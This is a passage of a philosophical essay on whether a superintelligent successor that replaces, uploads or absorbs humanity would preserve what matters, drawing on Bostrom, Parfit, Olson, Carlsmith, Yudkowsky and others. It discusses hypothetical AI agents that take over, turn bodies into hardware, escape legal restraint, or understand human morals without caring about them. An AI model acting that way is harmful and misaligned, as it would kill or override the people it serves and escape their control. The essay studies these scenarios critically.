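
Bostrom gave the best-known picture of what might go wrong in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society with more advanced technology and more intricate structures than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings. He called it "a Disneyland without children". If only beings with interests have moral status, and only conscious beings have interests, then such a society benefits no one, however large it grows.

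Some philosophers dispute that a being must be conscious to have interests. If a life goes well when someone gets what they want, and a machine can want things without feeling anything, then the pi machine benefits each time it finds another digit. Most people find this hard to accept, but it is difficult to explain why without repeating that the machine feels nothing. Bostrom's society could also contain things that are valuable for their own sake, such as an old forest, even if they benefited no one.

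In the replacement case, the machines are assumed to be conscious, but the people in it would have to find that out for themselves. We have more evidence that our neighbours are conscious than we would have for a machine that responded exactly as a human would, because our neighbours also have brains like ours and grew up as we did. The enthusiasts whom The New Atlantis criticises argue that the evidence is the same, but a machine that has learned from human writing could describe love, pain and boredom fluently whether or not it felt them.

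Researchers have looked inside the machines instead. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Those systems are now several generations old. The method also assumes that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, which Searle and Seth don't accept.

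Consciousness is too common to set humans apart, since dogs almost certainly have it. It also does not explain what is wrong with a superintelligence absorbing everyone into a single mind. That mind may be conscious, and its experience may be richer than any person's has ever been. Someone who cares only whether the world contains experience, and how good it is, might see no loss. Anyone who does see a loss must value something besides experience, such as the separate people who were absorbed.

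### Nature's victory

C. S. Lewis thought that physicalists face a different danger. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that if people treat human beings as mere nature, nature will end up ruling them. When humanity conquers nature, he wrote, the power always goes to particular people, who can use it on others, as when aeroplanes drop bombs. Earlier generations can also use it on later ones. Lewis imagined a generation that masters human nature and can give its descendants any values it likes. He called the few people who would choose those values the "conditioners".

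Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis believed that they used to answer to the same morality they taught. He called it the Tao, and thought that it was objective and that most cultures had recognised it. The conditioners see morality as a product to be designed. They can't rely on a sense of duty to choose which morality to instil, because they are deciding what counts as duty. According to Lewis, only their impulses remain to guide them, and these come from heredity, digestion and the weather. He wrote that "if man chooses to treat himself as raw material, raw material he will be", and concluded that nature would rule the conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

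Joe Carlsmith, who examines the book in an essay on AI and control over future values, disagrees with that last claim, arguing that treating something as natural can't make it so. If human values are part of nature, they already were when Roman fathers taught their sons to die for their country, and if they aren't, brain science can't change that. He borrows Lewis's example of trees. A logger doesn't make a tree less beautiful by seeing it only as timber, but he does by cutting it into beams. Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that people who regard their values as raw material might ruin them.

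Carlsmith also denies that naturalists have only impulses to guide them. Naturalists "can be vegetarians and tree-huggers and art critics and Zen masters", he writes. If the conditioners could make themselves love suffering, they could refuse because they love joy and the change would lead them to destroy it. Lewis would object that they are then using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith accepts that there may be no standard outside human values, but he doesn't think that this makes the decision confused. Most of us could turn down a pill that made us enjoy cruelty without appealing to a neutral standard.

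Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis saw tyranny in too many places. If someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, choosing to create Bob doesn't enslave him. Bob acts on his own reasons, even though someone else chose what sort of reasons he would have. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps would be quite different. The machines in the replacement case are more like Bob, while people absorbed without their consent are more like Alice. Carlsmith admits that the line isn't always clear. A small child has no settled values to respect, and if there is no objective morality, it is hard to say exactly how teaching her to share differs from conditioning her.

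Carlsmith is more convincing than Lewis on whether values can be natural. Even if Lewis were right that only an objective morality can prevent tyranny, that would be a reason to hope one exists, not evidence that it does. But Carlsmith's reply assumes that the conditioners already love joy, trees and other people. He can think of a forest as carbon and water and still want to leave it standing, while the pi machine can think of it the same way and has no reason to leave it there. Lewis's bleak description therefore fits the machine much better than it fits human naturalists.

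### From composition to goals

If physicalism is true, engineers could still build an agent that protects human beings, one that replaces them with happier machines, or one that calculates pi, and each agent could have a correct understanding of physics. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how. The levelling argument makes the same unexplained move from what humans are made of to what an agent may do with them.

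Other accounts of human nature have the same gap. Stewart argues that humans should be "the leaders of the universe" because only beings with a central nervous system can feel. His argument needs a further premise, perhaps that those who can feel the consequences of a decision should be the ones to make it. That principle is attractive, but it is a moral claim rather than a fact about nerves, and taken literally it would include mice among the decision-makers. Belief in the soul doesn't provide a goal by itself either. If souls live forever, someone might conclude that killing people does them little harm. The Church concludes the opposite because it also teaches that nobody may take an innocent life.

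A moral realist like Lewis might reply that there are also facts about value, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them. Perhaps it would, but not by listing what people are made of. It might also learn that something is good without caring about it.

Facts about what a thing is made of become important when they are combined with a premise about value. An agent that ought to prevent suffering, for example, has to know what can suffer, and it could do terrible things if it were wrong about whales or uploaded minds. An agent with a complete and correct theory of what people are made of would know how to cure them, copy them or use them as building material, but it could not work out from that theory alone which of these it should do.

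## Whether people survive uploading, merging or being absorbed

An upload could be conscious without being the person who was scanned. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even if the twin lived on. So even a reader who thinks a computer can be conscious has to ask separately whether the person survives uploading.

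The question about uploading is whether the person still exists afterward. When we say that a man came back from the war a different person, we mean only that his character changed, and his mother is still right to welcome him home as her son. In the upload case, the agent turns the old bodies into hardware, so if people don't survive uploading, everybody on Earth dies.

### Animals and minds

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, calls it an "extravagant assumption" that technology could transfer a person from a human organism to a computer. He is a leading defender of *animalism*, the view that each of us is a living human animal. The main argument for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* presents it, is that a human animal is sitting where you are, and it can presumably think because it has a healthy brain. If you were something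 other than that animal, two thinkers would be reading this sentence, and neither could tell which one it was. Animalism also fits the ordinary belief that an ultrasound picture can show someone you later meet, even though a twelve-week-old foetus has no memories or beliefs to pass on.

An animal can't move into a computer by sending information there. If animalism is true, everyone dies in the upload case, and the uploads are new people who mistakenly believe they once had bodies.

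Most philosophers writing about personal identity since the early twentieth century have preferred some form of *psychological continuity*, the view that you are whichever later being inherits your mind. The view goes back to John Locke, who in 1694 described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. People often credit him with the simpler idea that you are whoever had the experiences you can remember, though it is uncertain whether he held it.

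That simpler idea fails because it leads to a contradiction. Suppose a student pays a library fine. In middle age, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers being a lawyer but nothing from her student days. If memory makes them the same person, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, so the student must be the old woman. Yet the old woman doesn't remember being the student, so by the same test they are different people. Defenders therefore appeal to overlapping chains of memory, and they also count beliefs, plans and character traits as links.

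Brain transplants provide the strongest intuitive support for the psychological continuity view. If surgeons put your brain into another body, the person who woke up would remember your life and feel sure that she was you, and most people would agree with her. Animalists have to say that you are still the original body, now without a brain, and they generally admit that this is hard to accept. But a transplant moves the brain itself, while an upload copies only information about it, and believers in psychological continuity disagree about whether copying information is the right kind of causal link for a person to survive.

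### Two copies

Chalmers thinks the first workable method of uploading may be to freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer. Suppose the agent does this to a novelist called Marta and, by mistake, starts the program on two machines. Both uploads remember her childhood and intend to finish her novel. Neither has a better claim to be her than the other, and they can't both be her, because they are two separate people.

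Olson argues that if you can't move into a computer when there are two uploads, it is hard to see how you could when there is only one, because the same thing happens between your brain and each computer in both cases. The usual reply is to add a rule that a later person is you only if nobody else has also inherited your mind. You would then survive one upload but not two, so your survival would depend on whether another machine also received a copy of your mind.

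The rule has stranger consequences if a scan leaves the brain unharmed. Olson points out that if Martians secretly scanned you and ran the copy, you would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with your body would finish the sentence. We could say instead that the person with the old body is you, but it is unclear why the body should matter only while a copy is running, if Marta can survive without hers when there is no copy.

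Chalmers imagines a harmless scan of Dave's brain that is used to make a digital copy of him. He calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions, because he is Dave. If so, it is hard to explain how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic that a person would survive a destructive upload, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before having one.

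Olson also imagines two societies that own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. But there seems to be nothing the Austrians could do differently from the British to get him. Olson thinks such puzzles are symptoms of a deeper problem, since they apply to teleportation as much as to uploading. Walker is less worried by the similarity between uploading and other cases. He argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the body-swapping cases philosophers already discuss.

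### One neuron at a time

Uploading could also happen gradually, like the neuron-by-neuron replacement in Chalmers's argument about silicon, but with tiny robots instead of surgeons. Many people would find this less frightening than the slicing machine, and they have a reason to, because each new part starts working alongside the old ones. Every thought still grows out of earlier thoughts. The slicing machine produces a file, and no thinking happens while that file is stored.

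The difference may be smaller than it looks. The robots could take ten years, an hour or a tenth of a second, and it would be odd if Marta survived at one speed and died at a slightly higher one. Gradual replacement can also leave two candidates for being the original. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined a man who kept the old planks as workers replaced them in the ship of Theseus, then built a second ship from them. The robots could likewise save Marta's neurons and reassemble them. A woman with Marta's original brain would then wake up while the upload was already working on the novel.

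In *A Response*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1987) describes a range of operations that replace anything from 1 per cent of his cells to all of them with exact duplicates. He clearly survives at the low end, and most people think that he doesn't at the high end. He thinks that in the middle, whether the resulting person would be him is an empty question. He compares it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting is the same as one that some people later started with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this and still asks isn't missing any fact. Parfit admits that this is much harder to believe when the question is whether he will be alive tomorrow.

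| Account | Scan and copy | Gradual replacement | Two copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living animal | Death | Death when the body dies, at the latest | Neither copy is the original |
| Psychological continuity, with a rule against two heirs | Survival, if copying is the right kind of cause | Survival | Death |
| Parfit's view of what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | About as good as survival, twice over |

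### Whether identity is what matters

The last row of the table comes from an argument in Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971). He supposes that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his character and memories. People have lived with half a brain, so he would have survived if just one transplant had worked. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. He can't be both patients, yet his relation to each of them seems to contain everything anyone wants from ordinary survival. Regarding the operation as death would be like refusing a drug that doubled your lifespan, except that here the two patients live the extra years at the same time.

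Parfit concludes that what matters is mainly *psychological connectedness*, not identity. Connectedness consists of the direct links that hold when someone remembers an experience, carries out an intention or keeps a trait. These links come in degrees and weaken over time. He imagines beings that divide like amoebas, and thinks the first of them would be as distant from a remote successor as he is from his great-great-grandson. Uploads who lived for ten thousand years could grow distant from their earlier selves in the same way. Marta might survive the scan intact, then gradually lose these links to her original self over the following centuries, especially if the agent kept improving her.

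In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". He tests this by imagining a scanner that copies him but leaves him alive with a failing heart. His replica promises to bring up his children and finish his book. Most people in his place would still be terrified, and Parfit concedes he would find it hard to believe that he had no reason to be.

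The divided-brain case is a strong argument against the view that identity is all that matters. It is weaker as reassurance about uploading, because each transplant patient has half of the original brain and an upload has none of it, so someone could accept the transplants but refuse to be scanned. Parfit would ask why it should matter how memories and character are preserved if the result is the same, but people do care about this, and many children would not accept even an exact replica of their father as their father.

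Parfit distinguishes two kinds of concern for one's own future. *Derivative* concern comes from other aims, as when a woman wants to live so that she can look after her daughters. *Direct* concern is the plain fear of pain and death. A good upload would look after the daughters whether or not it was their mother, so uploading serves derivative concern on any of these accounts. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) raises the similar possibility that uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us. Whether uploading serves direct concern depends on whether Parfit is right.

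Asking the uploads whether they had survived wouldn't settle the question. Each would remember agreeing to the scan and would sincerely report that it had worked, even if everyone on Earth had died. An essay in Nautilus warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it, and if everyone were uploaded, nobody would be left outside to notice.

### When two people become one

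In the absorption case, the agent links living brains together until only one mind remains. The nearest thing in Parfit's work is *fusion*, in which two people lose consciousness, their bodies grow together, and one person wakes up who remembers both lives. Compatible tastes survive. If one person liked Palladio and planned to visit Venice, and the other liked Giotto and planned to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and plans both trips. Incompatible desires cancel out if they are equally strong, and otherwise the stronger one becomes weaker. If a Labour voter who hates red hair fuses with a Conservative who loves it, the new person is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

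Parfit thought fusing with another person was neither clearly survival nor clearly death. People often welcome treatments that change their character, and he remarked that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death. He compared fusion to marriage, since people could choose their partners carefully and perhaps try a "trial fusion" first. In a 1987 reply to a critic who found fusion hard even to imagine, he agreed that it raises many doubts and said he had given it "little more than a glance".

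The comparison with marriage is the weaker of the two, because a married couple are still two people who can be in different places. Both comparisons also depend on the partners being few and reasonably alike. If we apply Parfit's rule to eight billion people, almost every conviction about God, politics or raising children is weakened or cancelled by its opposite. The surviving traits would mostly be ones everyone already shares, such as a liking for warmth and food. The resulting mind could remember every human life in detail without continuing any of them. The agent is also part of this fusion. If its aims are much stronger than anyone else's, absorption is closer to being eaten than to getting married, because those aims survive the fusion almost unchanged.

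People could share memories and sensations and still be separate. If two sisters, Leila and Noor, woke up every morning with each other's memories of the day before, they would still be two people, because Leila could remember Noor's quarrel with her boss and think that Noor was in the wrong. If they also began to feel each other's sensations as they happened, they would lose their privacy, but they would still be two people, because Noor could keep a promise that Leila wanted to break.

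Eventually neither sister decides anything alone. Leila's reluctance is now only one consideration in a decision that moves both bodies, just as a tired man's reluctance is one consideration when he decides to get up anyway. It is hard to see them as two people, although neither has forgotten anything. There was probably no exact moment when they became one, but sharing a will seems to have merged them far more than sharing memories did.

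The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* predicts that uploaded people would share memories and traits so easily that they would all merge into one hive mind. Uploading would then amount to absorption. This could happen, but it doesn't follow from the technology, because people might choose not to share so much, just as they mostly choose not to read their diaries to each other now.

Losing separate persons would also remove a moral protection. A student who gives up her evenings to pass an exam benefits later, but a citizen whom a government sacrifices for others does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* calls this the separateness of persons, and many people think it is why we shouldn't maximise benefits across lives as we do within one life. A single mind made of absorbed people would have no such reason to hold back. It could let a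 body in Lima go hungry to keep one in Oslo warm, and see this as no different from resting one foot by leaning on the other.

### What cells gave up

Some people who hope for a merger find encouragement in biology. Cells once lived only on their own, and now trillions of them form a body that can do things no single cell can. Very different organisms have also joined together, and when this produces a new kind of organism, biologists call it *symbiogenesis*. A lichen is a fungus living with algae or bacteria. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. These people hope that humans and machines could likewise form a larger whole, consisting of their interactions with one another rather than ruled by a separate giant mind.

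The parts of a body have lost much of their independence. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes. A liver cell keeps its membrane and a full set of genes, but it can't live in the wild or multiply freely, and it kills itself when it receives certain signals, as billions of our cells do every day. A cell that multiplies regardless may become a cancer. Joining can also kill some cells even when the species benefits. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately in the soil until food runs short. Then they crawl together, and roughly a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts the others up to be scattered as spores.

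People have more to lose from joining a larger whole than cells did. As far as anyone knows, a cell has no plans or point of view, so it can't miss its independence. The cells of a body are also nearly all genetic copies of one another, which is why it makes evolutionary sense for a skin cell to die for the rest. That reasoning doesn't apply to eight billion people who aren't copies of one another. The larger whole also might not stay a loose network, because brains, which centralise control, evolved separately in several groups of animals.

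People already belong to larger wholes, but they can belong to several at once, whereas a liver cell belongs to only one body. A nurse in Leeds may belong to a family, a union, a mosque and a hockey club, none of which takes up her whole life. If the union treats her badly, she can complain at the hockey club or leave. If a group demanded her whole life and cut her off from everyone else, her friends would worry that she had joined a cult. A superintelligence that absorbed everyone would be like that group, except that she would have no friends outside it.

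### Extensions and replacements

Sam Altman, who was already helping to run OpenAI, called merging with machines "probably our best-case scenario" in *The Merge* (2017). He says merging might mean electrodes in the brain, or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. He expects conflict if humans and AI are two species that both want to dominate the planet, so he wants "one team" whose members care about one another's well-being. In the alternative he describes, humans serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.

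Altman thinks the merge has already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. These examples are rather discouraging. He writes that he had become badly addicted to the internet and found the algorithms very hard to resist, which sounds more like taking orders than joining a team. A team whose members care about each other needs more than one member, so the essay doesn't support absorption.

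Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman must have something more radical in mind, because a superintelligence can't become a biological human and so humans could join its team only by becoming software. In 2016 Altman did call uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and say that he would love it. But Altman's essay never mentions uploading, and members of different species can work as a team, as a shepherd and her dog do. In May 2026, according to The Nation, he said that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them.

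Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes hopes like Altman's from *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Successionists would let newly designed machines displace us. According to Torres, people such as Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead want posthumans to be "extensions of us", meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded themselves. Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

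Torres thinks *Homo sapiens* dies out either way. Once posthumans ran everything, biological humans would be useless to them while still consuming resources the posthumans could use. Torres therefore finds it implausible that the two could continue to live side by side, an idea Torres calls the "coexistence view".

In the upload case the species ends, because everyone gives up their body. If some people refused, Torres's conclusion would also require the premise that posthumans get rid of anyone who is no use to them. That premise is a guess about what posthumans would value, since people don't usually treat their grandparents that way but have often done so to animals whose land they wanted. Torres also calls the whole outlook "pro-extinctionist", but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

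Extension and displacement can both end the human species, but they can differ greatly for the people in it. If survival requires only psychological continuity and the copying is good enough, Marta could still be alive after the last *Homo sapiens* has died. If Olson is right, people who hope to extend themselves would be replaced as surely as anyone displaced by machines, though the machines replacing them would have their memories.

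### Telling transformation from replacement

Someone watching the agent would have to judge whether people had survived without knowing which account of survival is correct. The most obvious evidence would be new beings that remember particular human lives and carry on what those people were doing. An upload that finishes Marta's novel and makes the apology she owed her brother is a better candidate for being Marta than an archive of her letters. Memory alone is a poor guide, because a mind that had absorbed everyone would remember everyone's life. Even memory and continued projects together don't answer Olson's objection, since a mere replica of Marta would also finish the novel.

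The ability to leave is better evidence of survival in merging than in uploading. If Leila can disconnect after a week and go home with her own opinions, she presumably existed throughout the merger. After thirty years, it would be harder to tell whether the mind had released Leila or created someone like her. The people in the upload case have no bodies to return to, though someone uploading gradually could stop after the first few thousand neurons.

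Informed consent is better evidence that the agent was entitled to act than that people survive. A patient can agree to an operation that kills him, and in the replacement case people freely agree to the end of their species. To give informed consent, people would have to decide beforehand, knowing that philosophers disagree about whether they will wake up. Approval afterwards proves very little, because someone whose views have changed, like Parfit's floating voter, presumably doesn't miss the old ones.

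The most useful sign that people have survived absorption as separate persons is that they can still disagree, and that their disagreement can change what happens. Arguing alone wouldn't prove this, because a single mind could make its bodies argue, much as a novelist writes both sides of a conversation. An observer would need to see someone refuse to go along with the rest and get her way, at least about her own life.

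The machines in the replacement case could quarrel, keep agreements humans had made, and finish novels humans had left incomplete, but none would remember having lived as a human. If the last humans gave each machine the memories and character of someone who had died, the case would become very like the upload case, and whether the dead had survived would depend on whether copying a person's mind preserves the person.

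## Whether a successor's values would keep what matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for pessimism about a successor's values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, human morals and what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of creatures who look nothing like us and trade goods we can't imagine. But he thinks such a strange and wonderful future will come about only if someone wants it, and that the future will otherwise be dull.

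### One missing part

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that people care about many different things. Someone listing what makes a future good will probably mention happiness and freedom but forget to add that the same day shouldn't repeat forever. He imagines an agent that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

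A second agent cares about good feelings but not about what the feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, although there was no discovery and no friend. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third agent is possible. He thinks several values would each be this disastrous to lose, but not all of them.

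Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might replay one experience for ever, because doing so is pointless only by standards like ours. An efficient agent explores only for as long as exploring is likely to be useful, then repeats the best thing it has found, much as someone new to a town tries several cafés and then mostly goes to the best one. Humans want novelty even when it isn't useful, because evolution happened to turn a useful habit into something we desire for its own sake. An agent without that desire could understand why humans find repetition pointless and still go on repeating itself.

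Some readers thought nothing important would be lost. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, one compares human values to the 8,000 parts of the function the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. Engineers could throw those parts away and work out new ones from the aim of winning. Another reader answers that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it wouldn't have wanted to trade them for better chess. The second reader is right about people. Friendship may have evolved because it helped our ancestors raise children, but few of us would give up our friends for a more efficient way to do that.

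Yudkowsky is less demanding in *In Praise of Boredom*. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from us, so a good future doesn't strictly require human inheritance and could come about by lucky coincidence. In the discussion of *Value is Fragile*, he rates the chance that an evolved alien species shares our kind of boredom as medium, and the chance that a paperclip-making AI does as low.

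An agent that lacks a value also does little harm unless it is powerful. A dog can chase the same ball all afternoon without endangering the future, but an agent that can rearrange everything to suit its goals is dangerous. A baker whose bad loaves are mostly underdone may find that darker loaves taste better, but the darkest loaf her oven can produce will be burnt.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, calls this problem "extremal Goodhart" and considers it the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen. A slightly wrong goal may rank ordinary outcomes the same way as the right one, but an agent that searches through every possible arrangement of matter will find extreme cases that the two goals rank differently. The world the agent likes best may then be no better, judged by the right goal, than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument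 is airtight, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the two rankings diverge.

### Averages and products

Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, has objected that the agents in Yudkowsky's examples differ from us in rather special ways, since each lacks something completely. To see whether smaller errors would matter as much, suppose the value of a future has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1.

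| Scores on the ten parts | Average | Product | Average, but zero if any part is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | About 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

If the value of the whole is the average of its ten parts, a future that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest is exactly as good as one that scores 0.9 on all ten. If the value is instead the product, the first future is worthless and the second is worth about 0.35, which is still far from "almost nothing". Small errors alone would reduce the value that far only if there were many more parts. With a hundred parts at 0.9, the product is less than 0.00003.

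But nobody has a rule for counting the parts. If friendship is one part with a score of 0.9, it multiplies the total by 0.9. If we split it into loyalty, affection and shared jokes, each scoring 0.9, they multiply the total by about 0.73, although nobody's friendships have changed. The numbers illustrate how fragility could work, but they don't measure how fragile value is.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a rule similar to the one in the last column. It holds that societal value is "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", meaning that past a certain point, more of one good can't make up for too little of another. Ruan is writing about human economies and deliberately offers no formula, so the threshold of 0.5 is only an example. Under a rule like this, value is fragile to the loss of a part, but not to small errors in every part.

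Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, prefer to treat the value of a future as something closer to a product of separate factors. They give the example of a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain, and whose well-being may be nearer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future can therefore be better than most of the alternatives and still fall far short of what was within reach. One that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7 per cent of the 0.48 scored by one that beats 999 in 1,000.

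Their conclusion sounds like Yudkowsky's, but they measure a different kind of loss. Yudkowsky describes futures with hardly anything good in them, whereas they compare each future with the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They call the best future more than twice as good as another if a fair coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain.

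Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example of a future that may fall short is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live freely and the Earth is a natural paradise. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best possible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Most of us would refuse to give up a common-sense utopia for a coin toss between extinction and something even better, and they admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

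The essay belongs to MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), which is about how people could avoid disaster and still miss a good future. In another essay in the series, *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) multiply the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would be if we avoid it. If the first number were 0.8 and the second 0.1, the expected value would be 0.08. Raising the probability to 1 would increase the expected value to 0.1, but doubling the quality of the future would increase it to 0.16. A successor's values affect both numbers, because Moorhouse and MacAskill count the end of the human population as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it.

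Simply multiplying the scores for the ten parts gives strange results in some of the five cases. In the stewardship case, people have love, gardens and lynxes, but no say in anything important. If having a say is one of the ten parts and scores 0, the stewardship case is worth no more than the conversion case, in which everyone is dead. Scores between 0 and 1 also can't represent a future worse than nothing, such as one full of torture. Allowing negative scores creates another problem, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a future with two terrible features could be rated as good.

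More plausibly, the parts play different roles. Consciousness may multiply the value of other things, since a symphony is worth much less if nobody ever enjoys it. A sense of humour is more like an addition, because a world of kind, curious people who never laughed would be sad but still much better than a planet of machines calculating pi. On this view, value is fragile in a few respects and robust in the others, which fits Yudkowsky's short list better than his demand for detailed inheritance.

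### Drifting descendants

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that human values would last even if humans stayed in charge. He argues that values have changed dramatically, mostly through competition, chance and economic change rather than argument, and that they will keep changing. According to the research group AI Impacts, he doesn't think AI is likely to destroy much more of the future's value than other developments would.

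In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument that fearing future machines much more than future humans is a prejudice against outsiders. People who worry about AI have this fear because they expect the machines to kill, steal and want worthless things. Hanson thinks they are wrong about both groups. He argues that companies will design AIs to fill jobs that humans have now, and that laws will restrain AIs as they restrain us. He also argues that our own descendants will come to have values we would find very foreign.

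Carlsmith thinks the first half of this argument is too hasty. An AI can fit into the economy without sharing our values, as embezzlers do, and laws may not restrain it once AIs have most of the power to enforce them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett gives a better reason to expect some similarity. He argues that AIs will learn from human data and so largely share our social and moral concepts. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suspects that people who expect such AIs to create little of value are picturing a paperclip maximiser. Learning from human data probably makes a random goal less likely, but, like a con artist who understands trust, an AI could understand our moral concepts without caring about them.

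Hanson also points out that his critics are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on us. Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks would be glad. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason did much to change people's values. If he is right, and the Greeks would be horrified by us even after hearing all our arguments, then their example suggests that our descendants will horrify us too, which is an odd reason to leave them alone.

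The drift of human values across generations can't excuse a superintelligence that kills people in converting the natural world. In *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a commenter parodies the idea that, because future humans won't keep our values anyway, we should be fairly relaxed about machines murdering us in the next decade. Drift over ten generations kills nobody, and parents can argue with their children and usually persuade them of some things. Human bodies have also probably limited how far values could move, since people have always gotten hungry, fallen in love and grown old. Machines would have no such limit.

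Hanson's challenge is harder to answer in the replacement case, because nobody dies early there either. Someone who objects to the machines' values would have to explain why they are worse than equally foreign values held by human descendants.

### Human paperclippers

If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, other people are dangerous too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with experience machines, which simulate a rich life. On Yudkowsky's account, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they controlled the universe. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. They think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians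 would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even two people with the same character could want different worlds.

Carlsmith worries that several assumptions behind the case for AI risk lead towards the conclusion that one could safely trust only one's present self to rule the universe. Even one's future self might read a book or fall in love and want slightly different things afterwards. Avoiding this conclusion would require showing that human values would converge, or weakening the assumptions. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view himself and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips.

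The case for expecting a bad outcome depends mostly on the assumption that one agent will control everything and optimise it as hard as possible. People with different values can live together now partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. Carlsmith suggests that aligning AI is therefore partly about the balance of power. A balance alone wouldn't be enough, because a planet divided between makers of staples and makers of drawing pins might be hardly better than one full of paperclips. Those with better values would also need enough power to protect what they care about.

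*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (Stafiniak and Claude, Anthropic's model, 2026) poses a dilemma for Carlsmith's worry. If Aztec priests who sacrificed children would come to agree with Norwegian social democrats after enough reflection, people can reach good values from almost any starting point, so value isn't fragile. If they would never agree, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss.

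The dilemma is a stronger objection to the idea that small differences between humans are fatal than to Yudkowsky's original fear. Aztecs and Norwegians all had human brains and childhoods, so their agreement wouldn't show that the pi machine would agree too. And if human values never converge, the machine's values can still be far from all of them. Stafiniak and Claude worry most that a powerful system could make a cruel but stable set of values permanent.

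### A successor worth having

An agent could have its own goals and still be a good successor. Christiano asked in 2018 when this would be true of an *unaligned* AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want. He distinguishes an AI that can suffer, and so has moral status, from an AI whose preferences we should be glad to see satisfied. Similarly, a tyrant in pain deserves treatment, but it doesn't follow that he should rule a country. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines Christiano's answer.

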